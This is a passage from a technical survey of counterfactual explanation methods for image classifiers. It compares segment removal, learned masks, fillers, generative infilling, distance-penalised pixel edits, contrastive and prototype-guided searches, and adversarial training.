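SEDC's 100% success rate follows from its design, since it runs until the class changes. The comparison doesn't test explanation size either, because the other methods had to return as many segments as SEDC had needed for the same image. The most informative figure is occlusion's 15.75%, because occlusion ranks the segments in the same way as SEDC's first round. When an image needs several removals, removing the segments with the largest individual effects rarely changes the class. A segment's effect depends on which others have already been removed, and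 SEDC remeasures it after every removal.

The paper tests SEDC-T on 2,121 photographs that the classifier got wrong, with the correct class as the target and a limit of 15 seconds. The search reached the target for 1,831 of them (86%). In all but one of the other cases, it narrowed the gap between the scores of the predicted and correct classes. The paper doesn't compare SEDC with SEDC-T on the same images, so it doesn't show how many more segments must be removed to reach a chosen class.

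Some of the explanations suggest a plausible cause of the error. For a beacon that the classifier mistook for a missile, SEDC-T blurred clouds that look like an exhaust plume. For revolvers labelled "pencil sharpener", it blurred the cylinder. An untargeted search could have ended in a third class without helping the user understand why the classifier missed the revolver.

### Learning the shape of the removed region

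SEDC can only remove whole segments, so a poor segmentation limits what it can find. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead learn the removed region by gradient descent. They give each position $u$ in the image a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original content and 0 replaces it completely. With $\Phi(x; m)$ for the resulting image, the search solves

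$$\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + p_c\bigl(\Phi(x; m)\bigr)$$

The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes, and the second is the classifier's confidence in $c$. Fong and Vedaldi call $c$ the "target class", but the search is untargeted because it only lowers the confidence in $c$.

It also has no rule for stopping when the label changes. It begins with a circular mask in the middle of the image, just large enough to produce 99% of the drop in confidence that blurring the whole image would cause. Over 300 steps, it then reshapes the mask to remove less while keeping the confidence low. SEDC instead starts from the intact image, removes parts of it, and stops when the predicted class first changes.

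Minimising this formula directly tends to produce masks that exploit quirks of the network. For example, one mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole, the object being classified, in place. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and randomly shift the image by a few pixels during the search.

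With these changes, the masks often covered only part of the object, such as the face of a Pekinese or the upper half of a truck. For a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce, and the training photographs for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars. Fong and Vedaldi also applied simplified versions of their masks to 5,000 images with three fillers. The confidence fell quickly with all three, although they had learned the masks using only blur. This suggests that the location of the masks matters, not only the interaction between mask and filler.

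Most of these tests measure how far $p_c$ falls, not which class replaces $c$. The exception is a test on 5,000 adversarial examples, where the mask was meant to suppress the false label. The clean image's label returned to first place in 40.64% of cases and was always among the top five. Untargeted removal can therefore lead back to a sensible class, though in most of these cases another class ranked first.

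A follow-up, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), drops the weight $\lambda$. It finds the best mask of a fixed area, then looks for the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score. The main version keeps the region inside the mask and removes the rest, so it shows which part of the image is enough to preserve the prediction, rather than which part would change the prediction if removed.

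### What to put in place of the removed part

The filler affects the results of all these methods because the classifier also processes whatever replaces the removed part. Vermeire and Martens tried four fillers (blur, average colour, random values and inpainting, which continues the surroundings into the gap) and chose blur because it altered the picture least. In the preprint, they expect blur to work well when details decide the class, but less well when shapes and edges do, because blurring leaves the outline in place. For classes that depend on shapes and edges, such as warplane, they consider the average colour more suitable.

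In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the bird out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and filled the hole in four ways. They then checked how often a classifier still predicted the right species, to measure how much evidence each filling method left behind.

| Filler | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
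| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting by a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A low figure may mean that the bird is gone or that the picture has become too strange to classify, so the result for noise doesn't show that noise is the best filler. Another of their examples illustrates the second problem. A classifier identified a freight car in a photograph with a confidence of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there.

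An untargeted search would count the grey background as a success. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a similar failure with brain scans. The classifier correctly found a tumour, but it switched to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. The errors consistently favoured "healthy". With such a bias, removing almost any part of the image moves the prediction towards the same class, and a user could mistake the blacked-out patches for the evidence of the tumour.

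Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adding a linear layer after the logits and training it so that the prediction for a partly masked image matches the prediction for the intact one. This takes little compute and leaves the original network unchanged, but it suits importance rankings better than counterfactuals. A mask that changes the corrected model's prediction may not change the original model's. And because some of the training masks also hide the decisive evidence, the layer may learn to keep a label that should change.

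No filler seems to solve the problem completely. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for one that removes information and still leaves an image similar to those the classifier was trained on. None of the existing fillers they tested did both, and neither did inpainting. With most fillers, the classifier made confident predictions even for images that contained only the filler. They propose using an image optimised so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, which balances the two aims better.

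Given the confident predictions, one can check an untargeted result by classifying an image made only of filler. If that image's class matches the destination class, the filler may have determined the destination.

In medical images, a dark or average pixel value can itself have a diagnostic meaning, so *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) also tries a filler made by averaging healthy training images. The results of its removal tests still depended on the filler, and it found no clear criterion for choosing one. In an untargeted search, this filler would also favour "healthy" as the new prediction, giving the search an implicit target.

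### Filling the gap with a generative model

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combine a learned mask with a generative model that fills the gap to fit its surroundings. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of removal for each pixel. At each step it draws several random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, classifies the results and adjusts the probabilities. The deletion version minimises

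$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1\right]$$

where $m$ is again 1 for the pixels that stay. (The printed formula penalises the pixels that stay, which contradicts the description in the text.) The first term is the log-odds of $c$, so this search is also untargeted. A preservation version does the reverse, looking for the smallest region that keeps the log-odds high after the generative model has replaced everything else.

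Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation, especially when the filler was an average colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes is enough. Adversarial examples can succeed in the same way. This would be a drawback of having no target, but the evidence is indirect, because Chang and colleagues did not compare deletion with a deletion search aimed at one chosen class. They add that backgrounds may also be easier for the generative model to fill.

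They used preservation for all the remaining experiments, so their main result comes from a search that keeps the prediction rather than changing it. They found that generative filling gives more compact regions with fewer artifacts than blur, noise or average colour.

Agarwal and Nguyen instead chose deletion over preservation. In preservation, the generative model has to fill in a whole background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do. On 50 photographs of birds, it added feathers and beaks to the background. Deletion requires it to extend the background over the object, which is much closer to its training. They therefore added the generative model to a deletion search that enlarges the mask until $p_c$ falls to 0.001, which is $1/K$ for ImageNet. The predicted label usually changes much earlier.

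The two papers don't contradict each other outright, because one is about how freely the search can operate and the other is about the quality of the filling. But realistic filling can lead an untargeted search to remove the whole object. Agarwal and Nguyen found that it often lowered confidence less than grey patches did, and lowered it substantially only when the object had disappeared completely. An explanation that removes the whole car from the scene is convincing, but it reveals little about which features of the car mattered.

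### What removal cannot reach

Removal suits an untargeted search because the evidence for $c$ only has to become weak enough for some other class to win. If the search removes everything, only filler remains, and the classifier will usually assign it to another class. Blur is a partial exception. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average confidence in the original class was still 0.32, so some probably kept their label.

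However, changing the prediction can require removing a large part of the image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for minimal sets of segments that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred, and often finds several for one photograph. If a bird's head is enough for the prediction, and so is a wing, changing the class normally requires removing part of both. When there are many such sets, the search has to remove something from each. In Vermeire and Martens's test on cats, one explanation had 16 segments and another had 23, too many to pick out a particular feature.

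Removal may fail completely when the new prediction must be a chosen target class. It can weaken the evidence for "warplane" or uncover weak evidence for "wing" that was already in the picture, but it cannot add the stripes needed for "zebra" unless the filler happens to create them. Vermeire and Martens accept this limit deliberately, arguing that any image can become a zebra if one is added, so such an explanation may not be useful.

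SEDC-T can fail on misclassified images even when the target object is visible. It failed within the time limit for 36 of 57 photographs of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desk", and for 27 of 65 labelled "desktop computer". These photographs showed both the mouse and the object named by the label, and the mouse was small. In one case, the search succeeded after 38 seconds. In another, it removed every segment except those containing the mouse, and the classifier predicted "fly". The overall success rate of 86% was measured on targets that were usually visible in the photograph, so the rate is probably lower for arbitrary classes.

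One remedy is to copy regions from another image. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes methods that take a second photograph from the desired class and search for the parts to exchange. Someone has to choose that class, so these methods need a target.

### Borrowing pixel values from other scans

The need to add evidence is clearest when the classifier labels a scan healthy. Masking can locate the tumour behind a positive result, but it can't explain a negative result this way. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* therefore takes pixel values from scans with a positive result. It uses no generative model, so that the counterfactual doesn't depend on what a second network has learned.

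The preparation uses ReX, a program that masks many combinations of regions and finds a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the prediction. The paper also uses "complete" explanations, which are minimal sets that are sufficient on their own and whose removal changes the prediction. The method stores one explanation for every positive image in a reference collection. For a new negative image, it then

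1. finds the closest positive image and takes the pixel values in its explanation;
2. places a small rectangle on the new image, centred where the explanation was in the positive one, or wherever a clinician chooses;
3. moves each pixel value in the rectangle one step towards the nearest of the borrowed values, and repeats this until the class changes or the image is too far from the original;
4. tries a larger rectangle if the class hasn't changed, and smooths the edges if it has.

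The method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so the result needn't look like a tumour. The paper accepts this because its aim is to audit the classifier. If a change that no doctor would call a disease produces a positive result, the classifier has a fault.

The tests covered 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. The method succeeded if the classifier gave the altered image a new class and the image's distance from the original was below a set limit. With complete explanations, it succeeded for 85% of the brain scans at an LPIPS limit of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin lesion images at a limit of 0.48. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them.

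At low limits, this method did better than a diffusion model, a generative adversarial network and a simple method that pastes the whole explanation into the image. At higher limits, all three had higher success rates on the skin lesions, but they made much larger changes, and pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion. On the brain scans, the adversarial network changed most of the predictions, but none of its images stayed within even the widest limit on ordinary pixel distances, which was the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the dataset.

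The method still depends partly on masking, because ReX finds its explanations by covering regions with a fixed value, typically black. The method also needs a reference collection that includes many forms of the disease, and the paper does not establish whether clinicians find the images useful. With more than two classes, the user would have to choose which class of images to borrow from, and this choice would make the search targeted.

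## Changing pixels under a distance penalty

Unlike a search that only removes segments, one that can brighten or darken any pixel can add evidence for another class. It could also replace the whole image, so it has to limit the distance between the original and the edited version.

### A weight or a budget

Write $\delta$ for the edit, so that $x' = x + \delta$, and $\ell$ for a loss on the classifier's output. One version of the search adds the distance to the loss, as Wachter and colleagues do, and another limits the distance:

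$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\,\ell(x+\delta) + d(\delta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\delta \; \ell(x+\delta) \;\text{ subject to }\; d(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

The first version needs a weight, $\lambda$, and the second needs a budget, $\epsilon$. In both, pixel values must stay within their normal range.

A weight on the loss that suits one image may fail on another. Suppose "warplane" leads "wing" by 2 logits, and darkening one pixel by $\delta$ reduces the lead by $4\delta$ but adds $0.1\delta + \delta^2$ to the distance penalty. The lead disappears when $\delta$ reaches 0.5. If the loss is the lead, a weight below 0.025 leaves the image unchanged, because the penalty rises faster than the weighted loss falls. A weight of 0.1 darkens the pixel by only 0.15, and reaching 0.5 requires a weight of at least 0.275. If another image has a lead of 0.5 and darkening the pixel reduces it by only $\delta$,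 a change of 0.5 still removes the lead, but the weight has to be at least 1.1.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, searched separately for each image for how much weight to give a changed prediction relative to the distance penalty. They started with a weight of 0.1 and ran 1,000 steps. If the prediction hadn't changed, they multiplied the weight by ten, and otherwise they chose the next weight by averaging. They did this nine times and kept the best edit. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, found that most of the time in a similar search on handwritten digits went to finding a usable weight. If the weight was too small, the penalty cancelled the changes, and if it was too large, the edit spread over too many pixels.

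Boreiko and colleagues use a budget instead, because the value of $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation. One budget worked well for most of their images, but some needed only a little change and others needed a new colour or shape. So they recommend letting the user vary the budget and watch the image change.

Without a target, the budget can also affect which class the image changes to. As the budget grows, "wing" may be the first class to overtake "warplane", while at a higher budget "airliner" may have the larger lead over "warplane". Finding the nearest counterfactual requires finding the smallest budget at which the label changes.

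### Few large changes or many small ones

The usual distances are the $L_p$ norms:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ the distance is the sum of all the changes, and with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A higher $p$ makes many small changes cheaper relative to one large change:

| Edit | $L_1$ | $L_{1.5}$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value changed by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
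| 100 pixel values changed by 0.09 each | 9 | 1.94 | 0.9 |

If the first edit leads to "wing" and the second to "airliner", an untargeted search choosing between them returns "wing" under $L_1$ or $L_{1.5}$ and "airliner" under $L_2$. In a targeted search, the norm can change how the edit looks but not its target class.

On ImageNet photographs, Boreiko and colleagues found that $L_2$ edits spread into the background, while $L_1$ edits changed isolated pixels to extreme, unnatural colours. They chose $L_{1.5}$ as a compromise. Standard attack algorithms take a gradient step and then move the image back to the nearest one within the budget, but no efficient way to do this was available for $L_{1.5}$. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the budget:

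1. Compute the gradient of $\log p_t$ at the current image.
2. Find the permitted image that would have the highest $\log p_t$ if this gradient were the same everywhere.
3. Move part of the way towards that image, and repeat.

Every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted, so the algorithm never has to correct a step. The first step covers the full distance between the two images, and later steps are shorter.

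The norm affects how the solution to step 2 distributes the change across pixel values. For $p$ above 1, each value changes in proportion to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, where $w_i$ is its gradient, until it reaches the end of its range. Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 10, 5 and 1. Under $L_2$ they change in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1, and under $L_{1.5}$ in the ratio 100 : 25 : 1. Under $L_1$, the whole budget goes to the first value until it reaches the end of its range, then to the second.

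Boreiko and colleagues compared the three norms on a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, because image edits made for an ordinary classifier tend to turn into adversarial noise. They also showed 18 machine learning researchers three edited versions of each of 94 images, and the researchers marked which versions had each property.

| | $L_1$ | $L_{1.5}$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 400 | 50 | 12 |
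| FID (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap between the changed area and the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of images differs from a set of real ones in the features a neural network extracts. The evidence is clearly against $L_1$, but $L_{1.5}$ is only slightly better than $L_2$. For the same classifier before its last round of training, $L_2$ had a better FID than $L_{1.5}$, 15.6 compared with 16.4. The results also depend on the budgets, which aren't directly comparable across norms.

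All these edits had a fixed target, but the algorithm can also follow the gradient of an untargeted loss. However, a target was useful for finding faults in the classifier. When Boreiko and colleagues turned photographs of other things, such as a bell pepper, into "granny smith", marks resembling text kept appearing. Of the 1,300 training photographs of this apple, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those watermarks came from the same picture agency. Adding that agency's watermark to test photographs made an ordinary ResNet50 wrongly predict "granny smith" more often, and the share of its "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. An untargeted search would reveal such a fault only if it happened to end in that class.

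### The Contrastive Explanations Method

Dhurandhar and colleagues' method does search without a target. They argue that an explanation should also mention what is absent. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, whereas sputum and chills would suggest pneumonia. In medicine, such telling absences are called pertinent negatives. For an image, a pertinent negative is a small set of features that would change the prediction if someone added them. (The method also finds pertinent positives, which are features already in the image that are enough to produce the prediction on their own.)

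To find a pertinent negative, the method solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \max\Bigl(z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j,\, -\kappa\Bigr) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}(x') \rVert_2^2$$

where $\delta$ may only add to the image. On handwritten digits, which are white on black, this means that the search can brighten pixels but not darken them.

The first term is the hinge on the untargeted margin, which accepts any class that overtakes $c$.

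The next two terms form the elastic net, a penalty that combines $L_1$ with the square of $L_2$. The $L_1$ part keeps most pixels unchanged, and the squared part discourages very large changes to single pixels. After every gradient step, the optimiser shrinks each pixel's change by $\beta$ and sets any change smaller than $\beta$ to zero. With the paper's value of $\beta = 0.1$, changes of 0.35, 0.12 and 0.06 become 0.25, 0.02 and 0. The method returns the edit with the lowest elastic net penalty among those that change the prediction.

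The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on real digits, so it reconstructs digits well and other patterns badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that $x'$ doesn't look like a digit.

In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a handwritten digit "3". The search has no target class. It starts from the unchanged image and adds a short horizontal line at the top, which changes the prediction to "5". The explanation is that the image is a 3 because it contains certain strokes and lacks that line. Other searches turned a 4 into a 9, a 0 into an 8, and a 1 into a 6. With the autoencoder term, the added strokes were often thicker and easier to recognise.

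The rule against removing anything also limits which classes the search can reach. Turning a typical 7 into a 1 requires removing the bar at the top, so this search can't do it, even if 1 is the nearest class when removal is allowed. The search therefore returns the nearest class it can reach by adding strokes.

Dhurandhar and colleagues report that every pertinent negative changed the prediction, as expected, since the method selects only edits that do. In a test on company invoices, the classifier had three classes: low, medium and high risk. Because the target was left open, a medium-risk invoice could move in either direction. In one case, the smallest change led to high risk, and the pertinent negative was that the supplier was not on any list of forbidden parties. A user who wanted to know why the risk wasn't low would have needed to set low risk as the target.

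Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful when the classes are similar, like flu and pneumonia. An aeroplane lacks so many features of a microwave oven that listing them would overwhelm the user. An untargeted search reduces this problem by looking for the closest class, but the problem remains if even that class looks very different.

### Adding something to a colour photograph

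On a black background, a pixel with the value zero is empty and brightening it adds something, but a colour photograph has no such value. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty and any move away from it as an addition, although they tested their image method only on digits and brain scan data.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, explain why this doesn't carry over well. The background can have any colour. If a dark aircraft flies in a bright sky, raising its pixel values until they match the sky makes the aircraft disappear, even though the edit only adds to those values. Each pixel also has three colour values, and raising them independently can produce an unnatural image. Even when the result looks realistic, a person may not be able to say what the edit added.

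Their solution is to define addition through attributes rather than pixels. For photographs of faces, they train a separate classifier for each of several attributes, such as high cheekbones or black hair. Each gives a score, $g_i$, that rises when the attribute is more visible. The search then minimises

$$\gamma \sum_i \max\{g_i(x) - g_i(x'),\, 0\} + \beta \lVert g(x') \rVert_1 + \lambda \max\Bigl(z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j,\, -\kappa\Bigr) + \eta \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \nu \lVert u - u' \rVert_2^2$$

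The first term penalises any attribute that becomes weaker, so the edit should add attributes without removing any. The second keeps attribute scores low overall, so that only a few grow. The third is the same untargeted hinge as before. The last two keep the edited image close to the original in both its pixels and $u$, the code from which a generative model produces the image. The search changes $u$ rather than the pixels directly, so every candidate is an image the model can produce.

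For skin lesions and clothing, where no attributes were available, Luss and colleagues trained a generative model whose code has separate factors and selected the factors a person could interpret. They also had to decide which direction of each factor counts as adding something, for example whether making a lesion lighter adds something to it.

This makes the additions easy to name, but it limits the explanation to attributes that someone has listed or a model has learned. If a face classifier relied on a watermark and no attribute described watermarks, the explanation could only involve other attributes, such as hair and cheekbones.

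### Asking a library for any other class

Alibi, an open-source Python library from the company Seldon, offers an untargeted search as a setting. Seldon's *CF*, a page of its documentation, gives the loss, a version of Wachter and colleagues' formula, as

$$(p_t - 1)^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_1$$

when the desired probability has its default value of 1. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller edit. The program first tries a wide range of values, for example from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$, to find where counterfactuals exist. It then narrows the range to find the largest $\lambda$ that still produces one.

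According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, the user can set the target to a particular class, to "same", or to "other", the default, which means any class except $c$. But the loss contains $p_t$, so the program needs a class $t$ to calculate it. According to Seldon's documentation, the user can leave the optimiser to find $t$, but there is no explanation of how it does this. The simplest rule would be to take the most probable class other than $c$ at each step. The first target would then be the runner-up class. The target could still change if another class overtook it, but each step would tend to make that less likely, because the loss favours $t$ over the others.

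Whatever the rule, the program accepts an image only if the probability of a single class is within a tolerance of the desired value. With the default tolerance of 0.05, that class needs a probability of at least 0.95. If a "7" is changed so that the classifier gives 0.40 to "7" and 0.55 to "9", the image has a new label, but the program would reject it. By default, the program therefore looks for the nearest image that the classifier confidently assigns to another class, which can be considerably further from the original than the nearest image with a new label. A user can relax this by asking for a probability of 0.55, which accepts values from 0.50 to 0.60, but the program would then reject images with a probability above 0.60.

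Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances on MNIST* runs both kinds of search on the same handwritten 7, with a tolerance of 0.01. With "other" as the target, the search turns the 7 into an image that the classifier labels a 9 with a probability of 0.992. With 1 as the target, it removes the top of the 7, and the classifier gives "1" a probability above 0.999. Seldon warns that fixing the class can make the result less interpretable, because the search can't move to the closest class. This example hardly supports the warning, since removing the top of the 7 is easy to understand.

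The library also includes the Contrastive Explanations Method. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the weight of the autoencoder term is 0 by default, so a user who doesn't change it gets only the hinge and elastic net terms.

### Pulling the search towards the nearest class

Even with the autoencoder term, an untargeted search can return an image that doesn't resemble its new class. Van Looveren and Klaise show a slightly edited 5 that the classifier labels "3", although it still looks like a 5. The autoencoder doesn't prevent this because it was trained on all the digits together, and a slightly altered 5 is still a realistic digit.

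They therefore add a term that pulls the image towards a typical member of another class. The method sets this up as follows:

1. The classifier labels a sample of the training images.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its encoding.
3. For each class $k$, the method averages the encodings of the $K$ images closest to the original. This average, $q_k$, is the prototype of the class. For the digits, $K$ was 5.
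4. The method selects the class other than $c$ whose prototype is closest to the encoding of the original:

$$j = \arg\min_{k \neq c} \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x) - q_k \rVert_2$$

The search then adds $\theta \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x') - q_j \rVert_2^2$ to its loss. Without an encoder, it can use one real training image from each class as that class's prototype and measure distances in the original features.

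The method selects class $j$ before the first step and keeps it throughout, so an untargeted request becomes a mostly targeted search. The hinge still allows any class except $c$, and the image may cross into a third class on its way to the prototype. The method chooses $j$ by the encoder's distances rather than the classifier's scores, so $j$ need not be the runner-up class. Alibi's implementation also lets the user choose the prototype's class, which makes the target explicit.

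Van Looveren and Klaise tested six combinations of the terms, with 1,500 searches on handwritten digits for each. All six combinations included the elastic net.

| Terms besides the elastic net | Time | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 13.06 s | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Hinge, autoencoder | 8.40 s | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Hinge, prototype | 3.06 s | 835 | 1.16 |
| Hinge, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 s | 497 | 1.21 |
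| Prototype | 1.93 s | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 s | 1,116 | 1.19 |

IM1 is their measure of plausibility. It divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the new class by that of one trained only on the original class, so a lower value means that the image fits the new class better. Adding the prototype to the plain hinge cut the time by 77% and IM1 by 26%, both larger improvements than the autoencoder term gave. However, the average IM1 stayed above 1 in every version, so by this measure the edited digits still tended to fit their original class slightly better than the new one. The prototype also made the edits less sparse, because an image has to change in more places to resemble a typical member of another class.

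The prototype alone gave the best IM1 and the shortest time. This version doesn't need the classifier's gradient, which matters when the user can see only the classifier's outputs. Estimating the gradient from outputs takes two runs of the classifier for every pixel value, which is 1,568 runs per step for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and about 300,000 for a colour photograph with 150,000 pixel values. With the prototype alone, one run per step is enough to check whether the label has changed.

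Without the hinge, the classifier has much less influence on the explanation. It labels the training images beforehand and determines which edited images count as successes, while the encoder and the prototype determine the direction of the edit. Two classifiers that relied on quite different features would still produce the same sequence of edited images if they gave the original and the training images the same labels, though the label could change at a different point in the sequence.

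## Why pixel changes turn into noise, and three remedies

Van Looveren and Klaise needed a prototype because the classifier's own gradient often fails to produce a recognisable digit. Colour photographs make the problem worse. A search that minimises a loss and a distance on an ordinary network usually returns an adversarial example.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a photograph has 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and "warplane" leads "wing" by 2 logits. Suppose also that moving any one value in the right direction reduces this lead at a rate of 0.01. Changing a single value across its whole range then reduces the lead by at most 0.01. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ reduces it by $1{,}500\,\epsilon$, so 0.0013 per value is enough to remove it. That is a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels per value. (A file can't store a third of a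 step, but changing a third of the values by one full step has the same effect.)

A visible edit costs far more under the usual distances:

| Edit | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 0.0013 | 200 | 0.52 |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels changed by 0.3 per value | 2,250 | 26 |

Even if both edits lead to "wing", the search prefers the invisible one.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, by Elliott, Law and Russell, traces this account to Goodfellow and colleagues, who pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness. Elliott and colleagues add the network's depth as a second cause. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so a change in the right direction can grow from layer to layer. If each of 19 layers enlarged a change by 30%, the change would be about 146 times as large at the end. This helps explain why some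 attacks need only a few pixels.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) offers a reason why the search so rarely finds a real-looking image of the new class. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The network was trained on no examples from the vast region between them, but it still assigns every point there to a class. The closest image with a different label is therefore probably in this region, where the labels are unreliable.

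Changing the distance measure doesn't reliably help. A sparse penalty keeps the change from spreading over the whole image, but *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) cites an attack that changed the label of most images by altering a single pixel. Sparsity also excludes some edits that people would understand, such as Goldwasser and Hooker's example of lighting, which affects nearly every pixel.

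### Whether leaving the class open makes it worse

An untargeted search may seem more prone to this problem, as Chang and colleagues suspected, because any prediction other than class $c$ counts as a success.

Part of the claim is true by definition, since removing the requirement to reach a particular class can't make the smallest necessary change larger. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on digit images, reaching the closest target class took a much smaller change than reaching a randomly chosen one.

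But a smaller change is not necessarily a less meaningful one. If the logits were linear in the pixels, the smallest $L_2$ edit that brings class $t$ level with $c$ would be

$$\delta = \frac{z_c - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_c \rVert_2^2}\,(w_t - w_c)$$

where $w_k$ is the gradient of logit $z_k$ with respect to the pixels. The choice of $t$ determines which pattern, $w_t - w_c$, the search adds to the image, and the gap between the logits affects how strongly it adds it. If all these patterns look like noise, fixing a target only produces stronger noise. Suppose that "missile" trails "warplane" by 4 logits instead of 2, with gradients of the same size as before. The edit then doubles to 0.0027 per value, which is still less than one step in the image file.

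Experiments confirm that choosing a target class doesn't prevent noise. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) ran a targeted search on an ordinary network. The network quickly became very confident in each of two chosen classes, but only fine-grained noise appeared in the image. With their best loss functions, Carlini and Wagner's attacks likewise reached even the hardest target class for every digit.

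The evidence therefore supports the claim that an untargeted search needs less change, but only argument supports the claim that its result is also less meaningful. Testing the second claim would require running targeted and untargeted searches on the same images and asking people what had changed. Augustin and colleagues fixed a class for every counterfactual, so their results can't settle the question.

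### Training the classifier to resist small changes

If the patterns $w_t - w_c$ look like noise, one option is to train a classifier whose patterns don't. Adversarial training does this by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true class. The inner part is an untargeted search. For each training image, it looks for the small change that most reduces the confidence in the true class. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right answer. After this training, a change within $\epsilon$ is less likely to alter the label, so a search usually needs a larger edit.

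Augustin and colleagues extend the method to unrelated images in a variant they call RATIO. For these images, training pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes, again under the worst small change to each image. They added this step because a network with ordinary adversarial training can still become very confident in a class when no feature of that class is visible.

One method explains a prediction by finding the image with the highest $p_t$ within a fixed $L_2$ distance of the original. It uses no generative model, so that the classifier itself determines which changes are meaningful. In one example, all the classifiers mislabelled a photograph of a dog. One search raised the confidence in "dog" and another raised the confidence in the wrong prediction, both with distance limits from 0.5 to 3.

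On CIFAR-10, the edits added pointed ears to cats, wheels to cars and antlers to deer. These features already appeared at a distance of 1. Results were slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, misaligned features often made the edited images look synthetic. Augustin and colleagues judged these results by eye, and for CIFAR-10 they found little difference between RATIO and ordinary adversarial training in how well class features appeared.

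This resistance reduces accuracy. In the table, "attacked" means the accuracy after the strongest of several attacks within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, or 3.5 for the reduced ImageNet. The robust classifiers are the versions trained with the smaller of two budgets.

| Dataset | Ordinary: normal / attacked | Adversarial training: normal / attacked | RATIO: normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 65.0% | 93.5% / 70.5% |
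| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 75.8% / 37.3% | 74.4% / 42.4% |
| House numbers | 97.3% / 0.9% | 96.7% / 63.0% | 96.8% / 64.8% |
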